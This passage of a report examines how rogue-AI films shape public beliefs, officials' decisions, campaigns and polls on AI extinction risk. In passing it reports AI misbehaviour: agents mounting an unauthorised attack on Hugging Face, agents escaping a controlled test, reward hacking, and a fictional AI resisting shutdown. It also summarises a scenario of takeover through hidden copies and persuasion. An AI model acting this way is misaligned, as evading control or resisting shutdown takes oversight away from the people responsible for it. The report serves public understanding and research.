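In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023), an even higher share of respondents, 113 of 121 (93%), said that science fiction had influenced their views of AI at least slightly, though only 16 called themselves extremely influenced. The researchers recruited people through online forums, including some about science fiction and AI, and then through their own contacts. At least 41 respondents had a doctorate. Santos and colleagues reasonably describe the influence as modest and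 warn that their recruitment may have introduced bias.

Self-reports of this kind are weak evidence, even when people answer honestly. People can only guess what they would think if they had never heard of *The Terminator*, so they can't know whether it changed their views. Some will overlook a real influence, while others will remember a vivid film and assume it affected them. The questions also don't measure the direction of the influence, so a student who came away from *WALL-E* hopeful and one who came away from *The Matrix* frightened would both count as influenced.

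Surveys about whether films influenced people's views don't identify which belief changed. The students who watched *Robot and Frank* came away with a much clearer idea of service robots but were not significantly more willing to use one. If asked whether the film influenced their view of robots, many could truthfully have said yes.

### Belief in a takeover, and the effect of a female machine

No one seems to have published an experiment in which people were randomly assigned to watch a rogue AI film and then asked how likely they think a takeover is. Nor does anyone seem to have published a test of whether such a film changes what people think might motivate a machine, such as hatred, self-preservation or a badly chosen task. Negi and colleagues asked students a related question, whether AI will one day develop emotions and subjugate humans. The students' answers averaged 2.84 out of 5,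 but the question combines two claims, and someone could expect AI to seize power without having emotions.

Recent experiments on extreme AI risk have mostly used news or arguments instead of fiction. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The three experiments had more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to Neuroscience News. Reading about existential threats made people more afraid of them, at least for a short time, but they remained much more worried about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. The headlines imitated real news, however, which readers have less reason to discount than a film.

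Kestin and Soares (2026) measured belief more directly in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment if its development continued unimpeded. After the event, the median estimate was 70%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it.

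There was no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speakers wanted. Still, the difference between newcomers and experts resembles what Hughes and Kitzinger found in Britain, where films seemed to mislead people most when they knew little else about a subject. If the same is true of rogue AI films, an average across all viewers could hide a larger effect on newcomers.

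Two more experiments gave participants texts to read. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) included a "Doomsday" group, which read articles about severe, large-scale risks, to check whether a single reading session could shift opinions at all. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly gave AI experts one of four passages, including a vivid scenario of the near future and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. The scenario is the most like a story, but its author presents it as a forecast, so it can't show what people conclude from a story they know is invented.

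No published study seems to have tested whether a female film AI affects viewers differently from a male one. None of the menacing AIs in Bingaman and colleagues' pictures was female. Riek and colleagues' list of films included *Metropolis* and *I, Robot*, which both have a dangerous female machine. Having seen either film made no significant difference to attitudes, but a survey cannot separate the effect of VIKI, the dangerous machine in *I, Robot*, from that of Sonny, a much more likeable robot in the same film.

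Nader and colleagues asked whether people think of AI as having a predominant gender. Most (59%) said no, 14% said non-binary, 9% said female and 6% said male. Male machines outnumber female ones on screen by about two to one, so if people took their idea of AI's gender mainly from films, more should have said male than female. Voice assistants, which usually have female voices by default, may have had more influence on the answers. The survey did not test whether a machine's gender makes it seem more threatening or its takeover more likely.

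The table lists the experiments with random assignment first, then the before-and-after study and the surveys.

| Study | Design | Sample | Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues | Random assignment to a film with a friendly robot or a film without robots | 56 students | Willingness to use a service robot | No significant effect (0.16 points on a five-point scale, 0.12 after two weeks); clearer idea of such robots (1.00 point) |
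| Bingaman and colleagues | Random assignment to one of four texts and one of four picture conditions | 1,936 US adults | Support for AI | No significant effect of pictures alone (0.2% of variation); small interaction with text (about 1%) |
| Young and Carpenter | Random variation of a label and of question order; self-reported viewing | 1,000 Americans | Opposition to autonomous weapons | No significant effect overall; more opposition among keen fans, especially after a reminder |
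| Hoes and Gilardi | Random assignment to news headlines or none | More than 10,000 people in the US and UK | Fear of existential threats and concern about present harms | More fear of existential threats, but greater concern about present harms |
| Kestin and Soares | Survey before and after a talk, without a control group | 89 attendees | Estimated probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | Median of 70% afterwards; newcomers moved up most |
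| Brewer and colleagues | Same people surveyed twice, about six months apart | 1,936 US adults, then 1,205 | Change in support for AI | No significant link with science fiction viewing alone; small links in combination with news and conversation |
| Riek and colleagues | Single survey | 287 people | Negative attitudes towards robots | Less negative among people who had seen more robot films (r = −.281) |
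| Nader and colleagues | Single survey | 1,222 US residents | Belief that AI can take over the world | No link with using entertainment as a source; weak link with finding it realistic (24% against 19%) |
| Negi and colleagues | Single survey, self-reported influence | 151 students in India | Agreement that films had a significant impact on views of AI | 67.5% agreed |
| Santos and colleagues | Single survey, self-reported influence | 121 volunteers | Reported influence of science fiction on views of AI | 93% reported some influence, 13% extreme influence |

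## How officials, campaigners and AI developers have used the films

Experiments on audiences measure average effects, which can be tiny even if a film greatly impressed one powerful viewer, such as a president. A film can influence people in power in three ways. It can raise a question they had not thought to ask, help them explain a concern they already had, or change a decision, so that a government or campaign acts differently or sooner than it otherwise would have. A changed decision is the hardest to demonstrate, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the film. The best clue is usually what people were doing before they saw it.

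### Ronald Reagan and *WarGames*

*WarGames* opened on June 3, 1983, and President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the next day, according to the Reagan Library's list of his film screenings. *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, by the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), draws on interviews with participants and documents from the library to reconstruct what followed. The following Wednesday, during a discussion of nuclear arms talks with his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress, Reagan asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he told them the plot. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey came back a week later and said the problem was "much worse than you think". Memos and studies followed, and 15 months after the screening Reagan signed NSDD-145,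 a classified directive on the security of communications and computers.

The film prompted Reagan's question, but specialists had known the answer for years. In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, warned that people with the right skills could break into any network with users in unprotected places. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer, knew that the National Security Agency (NSA) had long been getting into Soviet and Chinese communications, and that other countries could one day do the same to America. Ware had also helped the film's writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, who weren't sure that a teenager could plausibly dial into a military computer. He told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a way in.

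David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this the "WarGames Effect". In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*, he says many scientists advise film-makers in the hope of scaring the public into supporting a cause. The advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two asteroid films from 1998, wanted people to stop giggling at the idea of an impact. Ware fits this pattern only loosely, since the writers approached him.

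The film's effect on government policy is harder to determine. By September 1983 officials had a draft directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). According to its CIA cover sheet, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a working group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and the NSA supplied the draft. The cover sheet describes the addition of computers as a significant change in scope and the NSA's role as controversial. Neither document mentions the film.

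The timing fits Kaplan's account, especially since computers were the new part of the directive. But the government already had a directive to update and another reason to include computers. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), the final text, explains that the traditional distinction between telecommunications and computer systems was disappearing. Officials could have written much the same directive if Reagan had not seen *WarGames*, though perhaps later and with less high-level interest. The directive doesn't mention the film, but that proves little, because few officials would cite a film in a national security directive.

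The directive also addressed only one of the film's two dangers, the teenager who dials in. It named foreign nations, terrorist groups and criminals as threats, but not a computer that can't tell a game from a war. Lasker told MEL Magazine that General James Hartinger, who ran the air defence command, loved the film's message about keeping humans in the loop because the Defense Department was always trying to get him to take them out. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, believes that more humans were in the loop after Reagan saw the film, but he gives no evidence. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched it with the Reagans, denies that films influenced the president's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, saying Reagan had formed his opinions long before. Weinberg also remembers that when the film ended, Nancy Reagan was the first to ask whether it could really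 happen.

In Congress, *WarGames* mostly helped people explain a concern. In 1984, committees considering the first federal laws against hacking watched clips from it, according to Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer. Reagan's directive had put the NSA in charge of computer security well beyond the military. Representative Jack Brooks didn't want a spy agency in that position, and he got Congress to pass a law undoing part of the directive. Official interest then faded. Kaplan told Knowledge at Wharton that it revived only around 1997, when an NSA team used commercially available equipment to break into the Defense Department's networks during an exercise.

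### Joe Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

The story that a *Mission: Impossible* film helped persuade President Joe Biden to regulate AI rests on one remark by an aide. On October 30, 2023, Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, reported for the Associated Press that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. In the opening minutes, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with Biden, said that if the president hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

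Biden's concern about AI began before the film came out. The film was released in July, according to WFMK, and in June he had told a group of civil society advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed to explain the subject. His science advisers also discussed AI at two meetings, and his cabinet at two more, in the months before officials drafted the order.

It also isn't clear that the film affected anything in the order. Boak and O'Brien trace the priority Biden gave to labelling AI-generated content to his worry about false images and sounds. He had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The Entity also imitates a human voice, which may have strengthened his worry, but Reed did not connect any provision of the order with the film.

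Within two days, Fortune (2023) reported that the film "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, a stronger claim than Reed had made. Reed seems to have been using a popular film to explain a concern the president already had, and the film made a better story than two cabinet meetings. The evidence of a film's influence is much stronger for Reagan, because he asked a general a question that the general then had to answer. Nobody has reported that Biden asked for anything after watching his film.

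### The campaign against "killer robots"

Campaigners against autonomous weapons feared that films would discredit them. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed key events in the effort to ban weapons that select and attack people without a human decision.

Films were part of the debate about autonomous weapons before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots existed, as Carpenter explains in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). Journalists were already using *Terminator* references in 2007. When the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scientists and philosophers, asked disarmament organisations for help, the organisations refused because of the hype around the subject. They worried that people would dismiss it as science fiction or accuse them of whipping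 up Hollywood-style fears. They did not launch the campaign until April 2013.

If that account is right, science fiction changed a decision and delayed a campaign. This is probably the clearest example of such an effect, but it relies on the organisations' own explanations. Groups with small budgets turn down many causes, and weapons that did not yet exist may have seemed less urgent than those already killing people.

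Once they took up the issue, the campaigners adopted the label they had feared. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, compared this to Tyrion Lannister's advice in *Game of Thrones* to turn an insult into armour. He thought that raising science fiction first would let campaigners drop it and talk about the real world, instead of leaving it as "the elephant in the room". Carpenter wrote in Duck of Minerva that others had told her the name was mainly for the media. The name does seem to have attracted coverage, though Young and Carpenter's later experiment found that it had no significant effect on public opposition to the weapons.

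The campaigners were more careful about mentioning films when they spoke to diplomats. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014, attended by delegates from 87 countries, none of the campaigners mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* in their arguments. The speakers who brought up science fiction were defending the weapons and wanted to dismiss the campaigners' case as hype. One expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2*, then said he would be objective and not demonise the weapons. The campaigners instead talked about "meaningful human control", and their reports discuss whether a machine could tell soldiers from civilians. Their mascot is a friendly robot named David Wreckham. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, pointed out that its first press release had said the campaign was not about the Terminator.

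Good Authority accepts that some people associated with the campaign wrote opinion pieces with science fiction in the headlines, but explains that editors normally choose those. This is a little generous. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* cites two pieces that Wareham published in 2014, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". One appeared on the campaign's own website and the other on that of Human Rights Watch, which led the coalition. Campaigners therefore did use films to explain their concern to the public, but they would have had that concern without the films, because it came from developments in military robotics and from the laws of war.

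### Terminator pictures and contests for hopeful stories

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about AI and other large-scale risks, would like to keep the Terminator out of discussions of AI altogether. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, complains in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute first talked about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". She objects that people then imagine a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", while real AI systems have no malevolence or human intent.

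A misleading picture of AI is a problem for an organisation that wants people to take AI risk seriously, because it makes them worry about the wrong fault. Readers who think the danger is a machine that hates people may feel reassured by a polite chatbot, and those who think it is an armed robot may see no reason to worry about software in a data centre. The picture also makes the subject easy to laugh at, as the disarmament organisations had feared.

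The objection is stronger against the pictures than against the films. In the films, Skynet attacks because its operators try to switch it off, not out of hatred, but a photograph of a metal skull can't show that. The pictures may also do less damage than Javorsky thinks, since Bingaman and colleagues found that pictures alone had no significant effect on support for AI. But they didn't test Javorsky's main complaint, which is that the pictures give people a mistaken idea of the danger.

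The Singularity Institute used the publicity for *I, Robot* to launch "3 Laws Unsafe", whereas the Future of Life Institute has encouraged people to write new stories. Javorsky, much like Vicsek and Pinter, argues that people can't steer towards good futures they haven't imagined. In the institute's Worldbuilding Competition, multidisciplinary teams invent futures with friendly AI. One entry has digital nations without geographical borders, another has AI systems that advocate peace, and a third has a centralised AI that manages the fair distribution of goods. The third is close to the arrangement in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", which horrified the elected leader who discovered it, so a future that some people find hopeful can easily look like a takeover to others.

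The institute also helped Hollywood, Health & Society and other organisations set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, which was first held in 2022 and rewards television scripts that show fair and equitable uses of AI. In one script, AI has moved all manufacturing and heavy infrastructure off Earth, and nature is recovering. The winning script is set in a town where AI serves every resident equally, until a once-in-a-generation murder shakes everyone. The contest sought hopeful stories, but its winner still included a murder, which supports the Royal Society's remark that perfect worlds make dull stories.

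The contests are at least meant to provide a picture of a good society, which the Budapest students lacked. But nobody seems to have tested whether reading the entries makes such a society easier to imagine, and an unproduced script will reach far fewer people than *The Terminator* did.

James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, said, "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen," according to an Associated Press list of AI films published by WTOP. He is claiming that his film should have changed decisions and did not. Its warning is limited, but Kyle Reese does blame defence computers that people had connected to everything and trusted to run it all, so a viewer could reasonably conclude that nobody should put a machine in charge of nuclear weapons. *WarGames* had made the same point a year earlier and in more detail. Neither film offers much help with AI that has no weapons.

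Cameron and Javorsky both want people to take the dangers of AI seriously, but they disagree about whether the Terminator helps. The disarmament organisations' refusal supports Javorsky's view, since the association with science fiction put off people who might otherwise have acted. But those people were professional campaigners with reputations to protect, and a film that embarrassed them could still lead others to think about a danger for the first time.

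### Stories as training data

AI developers have a reason to care about these stories apart from public beliefs, because language models learn from huge collections of text, including text about AI behaving badly, and may pick up the behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a possible self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a model learns that powerful AI tends to act against its developers' intentions and then does so itself. The paper cites a 2025 finding that training a model on documents about reward hacking (exploiting a loophole to get a reward) makes it more likely to do it. It suggests filtering "AI doom" text out of the training data, though this might make models less capable. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether such text affects behaviour by training models with 6.9 billion parameters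 on varying amounts of text about good and bad AI behaviour. Extra documents about misbehaving AI noticeably increased misbehaviour, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The models were small by the standards of 2026, and the researchers added synthetic documents, not film scripts, so the experiment doesn't show how much *The Terminator* or its imitators contribute.

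## Whether a takeover is more or less credible for resembling a film

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity or threaten its survival. The danger's resemblance to films is very weak evidence for or against it, but people treat it as evidence both ways. Some think the films make the fear more reasonable because film-makers saw the danger coming, and others think the films make it ridiculous.

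### What people tell pollsters

The number of people who seem to fear extinction depends heavily on the question. In June 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 43% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. A year later, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). By September 2026, 73% of adults were concerned about a threat to human survival, according to *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Opinion didn't necessarily swing this much, because people can be concerned about something they think unlikely, such as a house fire.

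Politico's survey, which The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) summarises, asked how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. In the US, 63% chose "moderate" or higher, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's conclusion that this many Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day". But that total combines people who think destruction almost certain with people who chose "moderate", which might mean a 5% chance to one person and 40% to another. Across the six countries surveyed, the totals ranged from 55% to 65%, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) ("People Want to Slow Down AI Development").

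Pollsters ask less often about losing control of AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, asked respondents whether various risks were good reasons not to develop superhuman AI. Respondents had already read that many researchers think such AI could arrive within months or weeks of AI that matches human experts, which may have alarmed some respondents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models "will act on their own to harm people", which is close to the definition of a rogue AI.

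| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 US adult citizens | Concern about AI "causing the end of the human race on earth" | 16% very concerned, 27% somewhat |
| Bryson Gillette | September 29–October 5, 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Whether AI systems "becoming impossible to control" is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 66% good reason, 23% bad reason |
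| Jain | May 29–June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| The Blaze, on Politico's poll | September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Risk of AI destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30, 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

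YouGov's question gives the best view of the trend because the company has repeated it. In 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults YouGov asked were very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The figure was 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, and 37% in March 2025, and rose to 43% that June.

Films don't explain these changes well. Concern fell by ten percentage points within two years, although *The Terminator* was still well known. Liberals and conservatives grew up with the same films, but their opinions have diverged. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

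News and politics are a more likely explanation. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit over fears that AI might wipe out humanity, and the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 69% of Americans had followed news of those calls, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, but with 1,277 respondents, the difference could easily be due to chance.

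Americans' expectations of how AI would affect their own lives had worsened before the warnings. In March 2026, 55% expected AI to do them more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, after the warnings, 53% did. The warnings may have affected fears of extinction more than fears about daily life, but no pollster seems to have asked the same people about extinction before and after them.

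Experience with AI is less consistently related to fear. In the summer of 2026, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But people who dislike AI also tend to avoid it, and the survey did not ask about extinction. People who know more about AI seem to fear it more. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 79% of those who scored highest on a test of what AI can do called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest. The test was partly circular, because respondents earned points for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, which are themselves reasons to worry.

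*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), which analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries, found that general optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of whether someone thought AI was good for humanity.

None of these polls seems to have asked people why they fear extinction. Bryson Gillette's respondents mostly got their information about AI from social media, traditional news and science communicators, but few people would think of a film as a source of information, even if it had influenced them. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) collected the fears of 330 Americans and found that they centred on AI getting out of control, which fits both the films and the news. Quinnipiac's results fit the films less well, since 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and only 33%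 about autonomous AI agents doing so. If rogue AI films were the main source of the fear, more people would probably have chosen autonomous agents.

### "We saw the movie"

In NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, a radio discussion from September 2026, the presenter Scott Detrow talked about AI taking over more of the drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. His reaction was "friends, we saw the movie". He was partly joking, but many people reason this way, and the argument can be set out in full:

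1. For decades, film-makers have shown machines escaping human control and taking power.
2. So many film-makers would not have had this idea unless the danger was real.
3. Real AI has begun to behave like the machines in the films.
4. A takeover is therefore likely.

A machine revolt makes a good plot whether or not it could happen, so its frequency in films is not evidence of how likely it is. Film-makers also learn from each other. A defence computer seized control of nuclear missiles in *Colossus* 14 years before *The Terminator*, so films on this theme are not independent forecasts. Nick Bostrom suggested that films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct, without warning and without a successor, because it would not be much fun to watch, though he thought this might be much more probable than heroes fighting off an invasion of robots.

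A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how little the films should count as evidence. Suppose someone thinks a takeover has a 10% chance before considering the films. Suppose also that studios had a 95% chance of making many films about it if the danger is real, and a 90% chance if it isn't, because the plot sells tickets either way. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 95/90 raises the probability from 10% to about 10.5%.

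Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, calls this mistake generalising from fictional evidence. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, says he first used the phrase in a 2003 talk. He explained it in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He is one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone, so he wasn't trying to play down the danger.

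Yudkowsky argues that viewers treat a film more like a historical case than a prophecy. People who had seen the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on August 29, 1997, but if someone proposes building a very smart AI, they object that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on some other planet. "The movie is not believed, but it is available," he writes. The students in Budapest did something similar when they first thought of *The Matrix* and then decided that they didn't expect it to happen.

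His other main objection is that a story cannot express uncertainty. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and another 20%, but a screenwriter has to pick one and fill in the details. The film's title then becomes shorthand for all those details together. Someone who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has started with one very specific possibility without first working out which possibilities deserve attention.

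Yudkowsky measures the evidence needed to single out one possibility in bits, each of which halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, identifying the right one takes 100 bits, and 98 of those go into narrowing the field to four. Starting with a film's scenario skips that narrowing, so the question "will it happen or not?" seems much more balanced than it is.

A film can still contain useful evidence if its writers did research. Yudkowsky allows that a novelist's choices may reflect what the novelist really expects, and should then get as much weight as the novelist's opinion deserves. Willis Ware, for example, advised on the hacking in *WarGames*, which counts as evidence only because of his expertise.

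The third premise is the best part of the argument because it concerns real events. Detrow's colleague Geoff Brumfiel mentioned the recent break-in at the company Hugging Face, in which some 1,200 AI agents coordinated an attack that nobody had told them to make. That is good evidence that AI systems can act outside people's control, and it would be equally good evidence if *The Terminator* had never been made. Brumfiel was not sure that the world was heading for a *Terminator* scenario. People who compare the news with films tend to remember the matches and forget the failed predictions, such as the nuclear war that Skynet was supposed to start in 1997.

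### "That's just Skynet"

Other people use the films to reach the opposite conclusion:

1. AI takeover is an idea from science fiction.
2. People believe in it because of science fiction.
3. If people got a belief from fiction, it is false or not worth examining.
4. Everyone can therefore dismiss the idea of an AI takeover.

The third premise is an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and the United States dropped two on Japan in 1945. *Armageddon* is a silly film, but that doesn't make asteroids any less dangerous. A belief that comes only from a film has no support yet, which is a reason to look for evidence rather than assume there is none.

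The argument about instrumental goals doesn't depend on a film, and someone who had never seen one could follow it. Critics sometimes judge the argument by its origins. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public assesses extreme risks, quotes a *Washington Post* piece that described the existential risk from AI as "derived from thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". A thought experiment can be right or wrong wherever people first discussed it.

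An essay in Flux mentions Skynet but also argues that there is no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI that could form a hostile intent or get around every effort to contain it. This is a proper reason for doubt, because it concerns machines and can be tested with evidence about them. An AI can pursue instrumental goals without hostile intent, and OpenAI's agents did get out of a controlled test in 2026. But getting out of one test is much easier than getting around every effort at containment, so part of the objection still stands.

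Some people dismiss the warnings because of who gives them. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* ("Americans Think AI Could One Day Destroy Humanity") reports that 26% of Americans in Politico's poll said AI executives talk about the end of humanity as a marketing strategy, while about half thought the executives were sincere. A financial motive is a good reason not to take an executive's word for something, but it doesn't show that the executive's argument is wrong.

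People who dismiss a takeover because it resembles a film also mistake one version of the danger for the whole danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of AI. If they do, there is a 30% chance that the AI takes over a military network, and if it does that, a 20% chance that it also has a robot army. The film version requires all three, so its probability is 0.6% (0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20). Ruling it out leaves the other 9.4 percentage points of risk, which become about 9.5% (9.4 ÷ 99.4) because ruling out one outcome makes all the others slightly more likely.

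Anyone who thinks the robot army is the whole danger will therefore underestimate the danger by a factor of about 17. Viewers may also make the opposite mistake and think the film version is more likely than loss of control in general, because extra details make a story easier to picture even though they make it less probable. The film version can't be more likely, because every case of it is also a case of loss of control.

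Dismissing an AI takeover because it resembles a film would be justified if an AI needed a military network and a robot army to take control. The film version would then account for the full 10% probability assigned to a takeover, and refuting it would remove all of that probability. Sceptics would have to show that an AI needs both, and Toby Ord's scenario, in which an AI relies on hidden copies, stolen money and persuasion, is a reason to doubt that it does.

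The best reply to the charge of genetic fallacy is the smaller claim that films may explain why people find weak arguments for a takeover persuasive. Someone who has watched machines revolt in films for thirty years may fill a missing step in an argument with a remembered scene. If films would make a takeover seem plausible to people whether or not it was likely, its plausibility to them is poor evidence that it is likely. This is a good reason not to cite the 63% in Politico's poll as support for the danger. The same reasoning could apply to experts. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, and nobody can say for certain how much his imagination contributes to that number. In the worked example, this reply gives a reason to doubt the 10% itself, unlike rejecting the film version.

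But the reply affects only how far people should trust their sense of what is plausible. The calculation about a machine and its off switch has the same result whether or not someone has seen *2001*. Experiments have also found little sign that reminders of films change most people's opinions, although no one has tested whether films make weak arguments more convincing. Resembling a film can also make a concern less credible, as when disarmament organisations refused to work on autonomous weapons partly because the subject sounded like science fiction. People who suspect that a film is affecting their judgment in either direction can restate the argument using a piece of office software that has a task and an off switch, then check whether any step fails.

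### Whether takeover stories distract from present harms

Some critics object that takeover stories may distract from other risks. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords considered fears for human existence exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* blamed popular culture in particular. One said that vivid stories about superintelligence are easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk doesn't necessarily lie there. The Flux essay suggests that AI companies may prefer to discuss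 a hypothetical threat because doing so requires them to give up much less than dealing with the harm they already cause.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the critics' claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments with headlines, the first two with 3,000 participants each and the third with 4,800. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same style. If the critics are right, people who read about existential threats should worry less about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, than people who read no headlines.

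After reading about existential threats, people rated AI's capability to cause them 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. They also rated AI's capability to cause present harms higher, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the 0.12-point difference could be due to chance. If reading about existential threats had distracted people from present harms, these ratings would have fallen. Reading about one danger from AI may make people think worse of AI in general.

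One result does favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests, chance alone would produce three or four apparently significant results. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .051). The third experiment was larger and found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily have been due to chance. Critics can reasonably ask for another experiment, but the results so far do not consistently support the idea that existential warnings make people care less about present harms.

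The experiments don't test a stronger version of the claim. People can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on extinction can't spend it on biased algorithms. Newspaper space and research money are limited in the same way. Hoes and Gilardi measured what members of the public thought immediately after reading, so their results can't show how officials, editors or funders divide their time and money.

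Other evidence suggests that fear of extinction takes up little of the public's attention. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only roughly 7% of those voters put AI among their two most important issues, almost the same share as among all voters (6%). Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern about AI more. Both findings predate the warnings of September 2026, which may have changed people's priorities.

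Hoes and Gilardi's participants read headlines rather than watching films. A film might distract people from AI's present harms more than headlines do, because it is more absorbing, or less, because they know it is fiction. Films could also cause the distraction Emilia Javorsky complains about, in which people worry about malevolent robots and overlook how real AI might escape control. To test both possibilities, researchers could randomly assign people to watch *The Terminator* or a film without AI, then ask them to divide a fixed budget among reducing present harms, preventing loss of control over ordinary software, and defending against armed robots.
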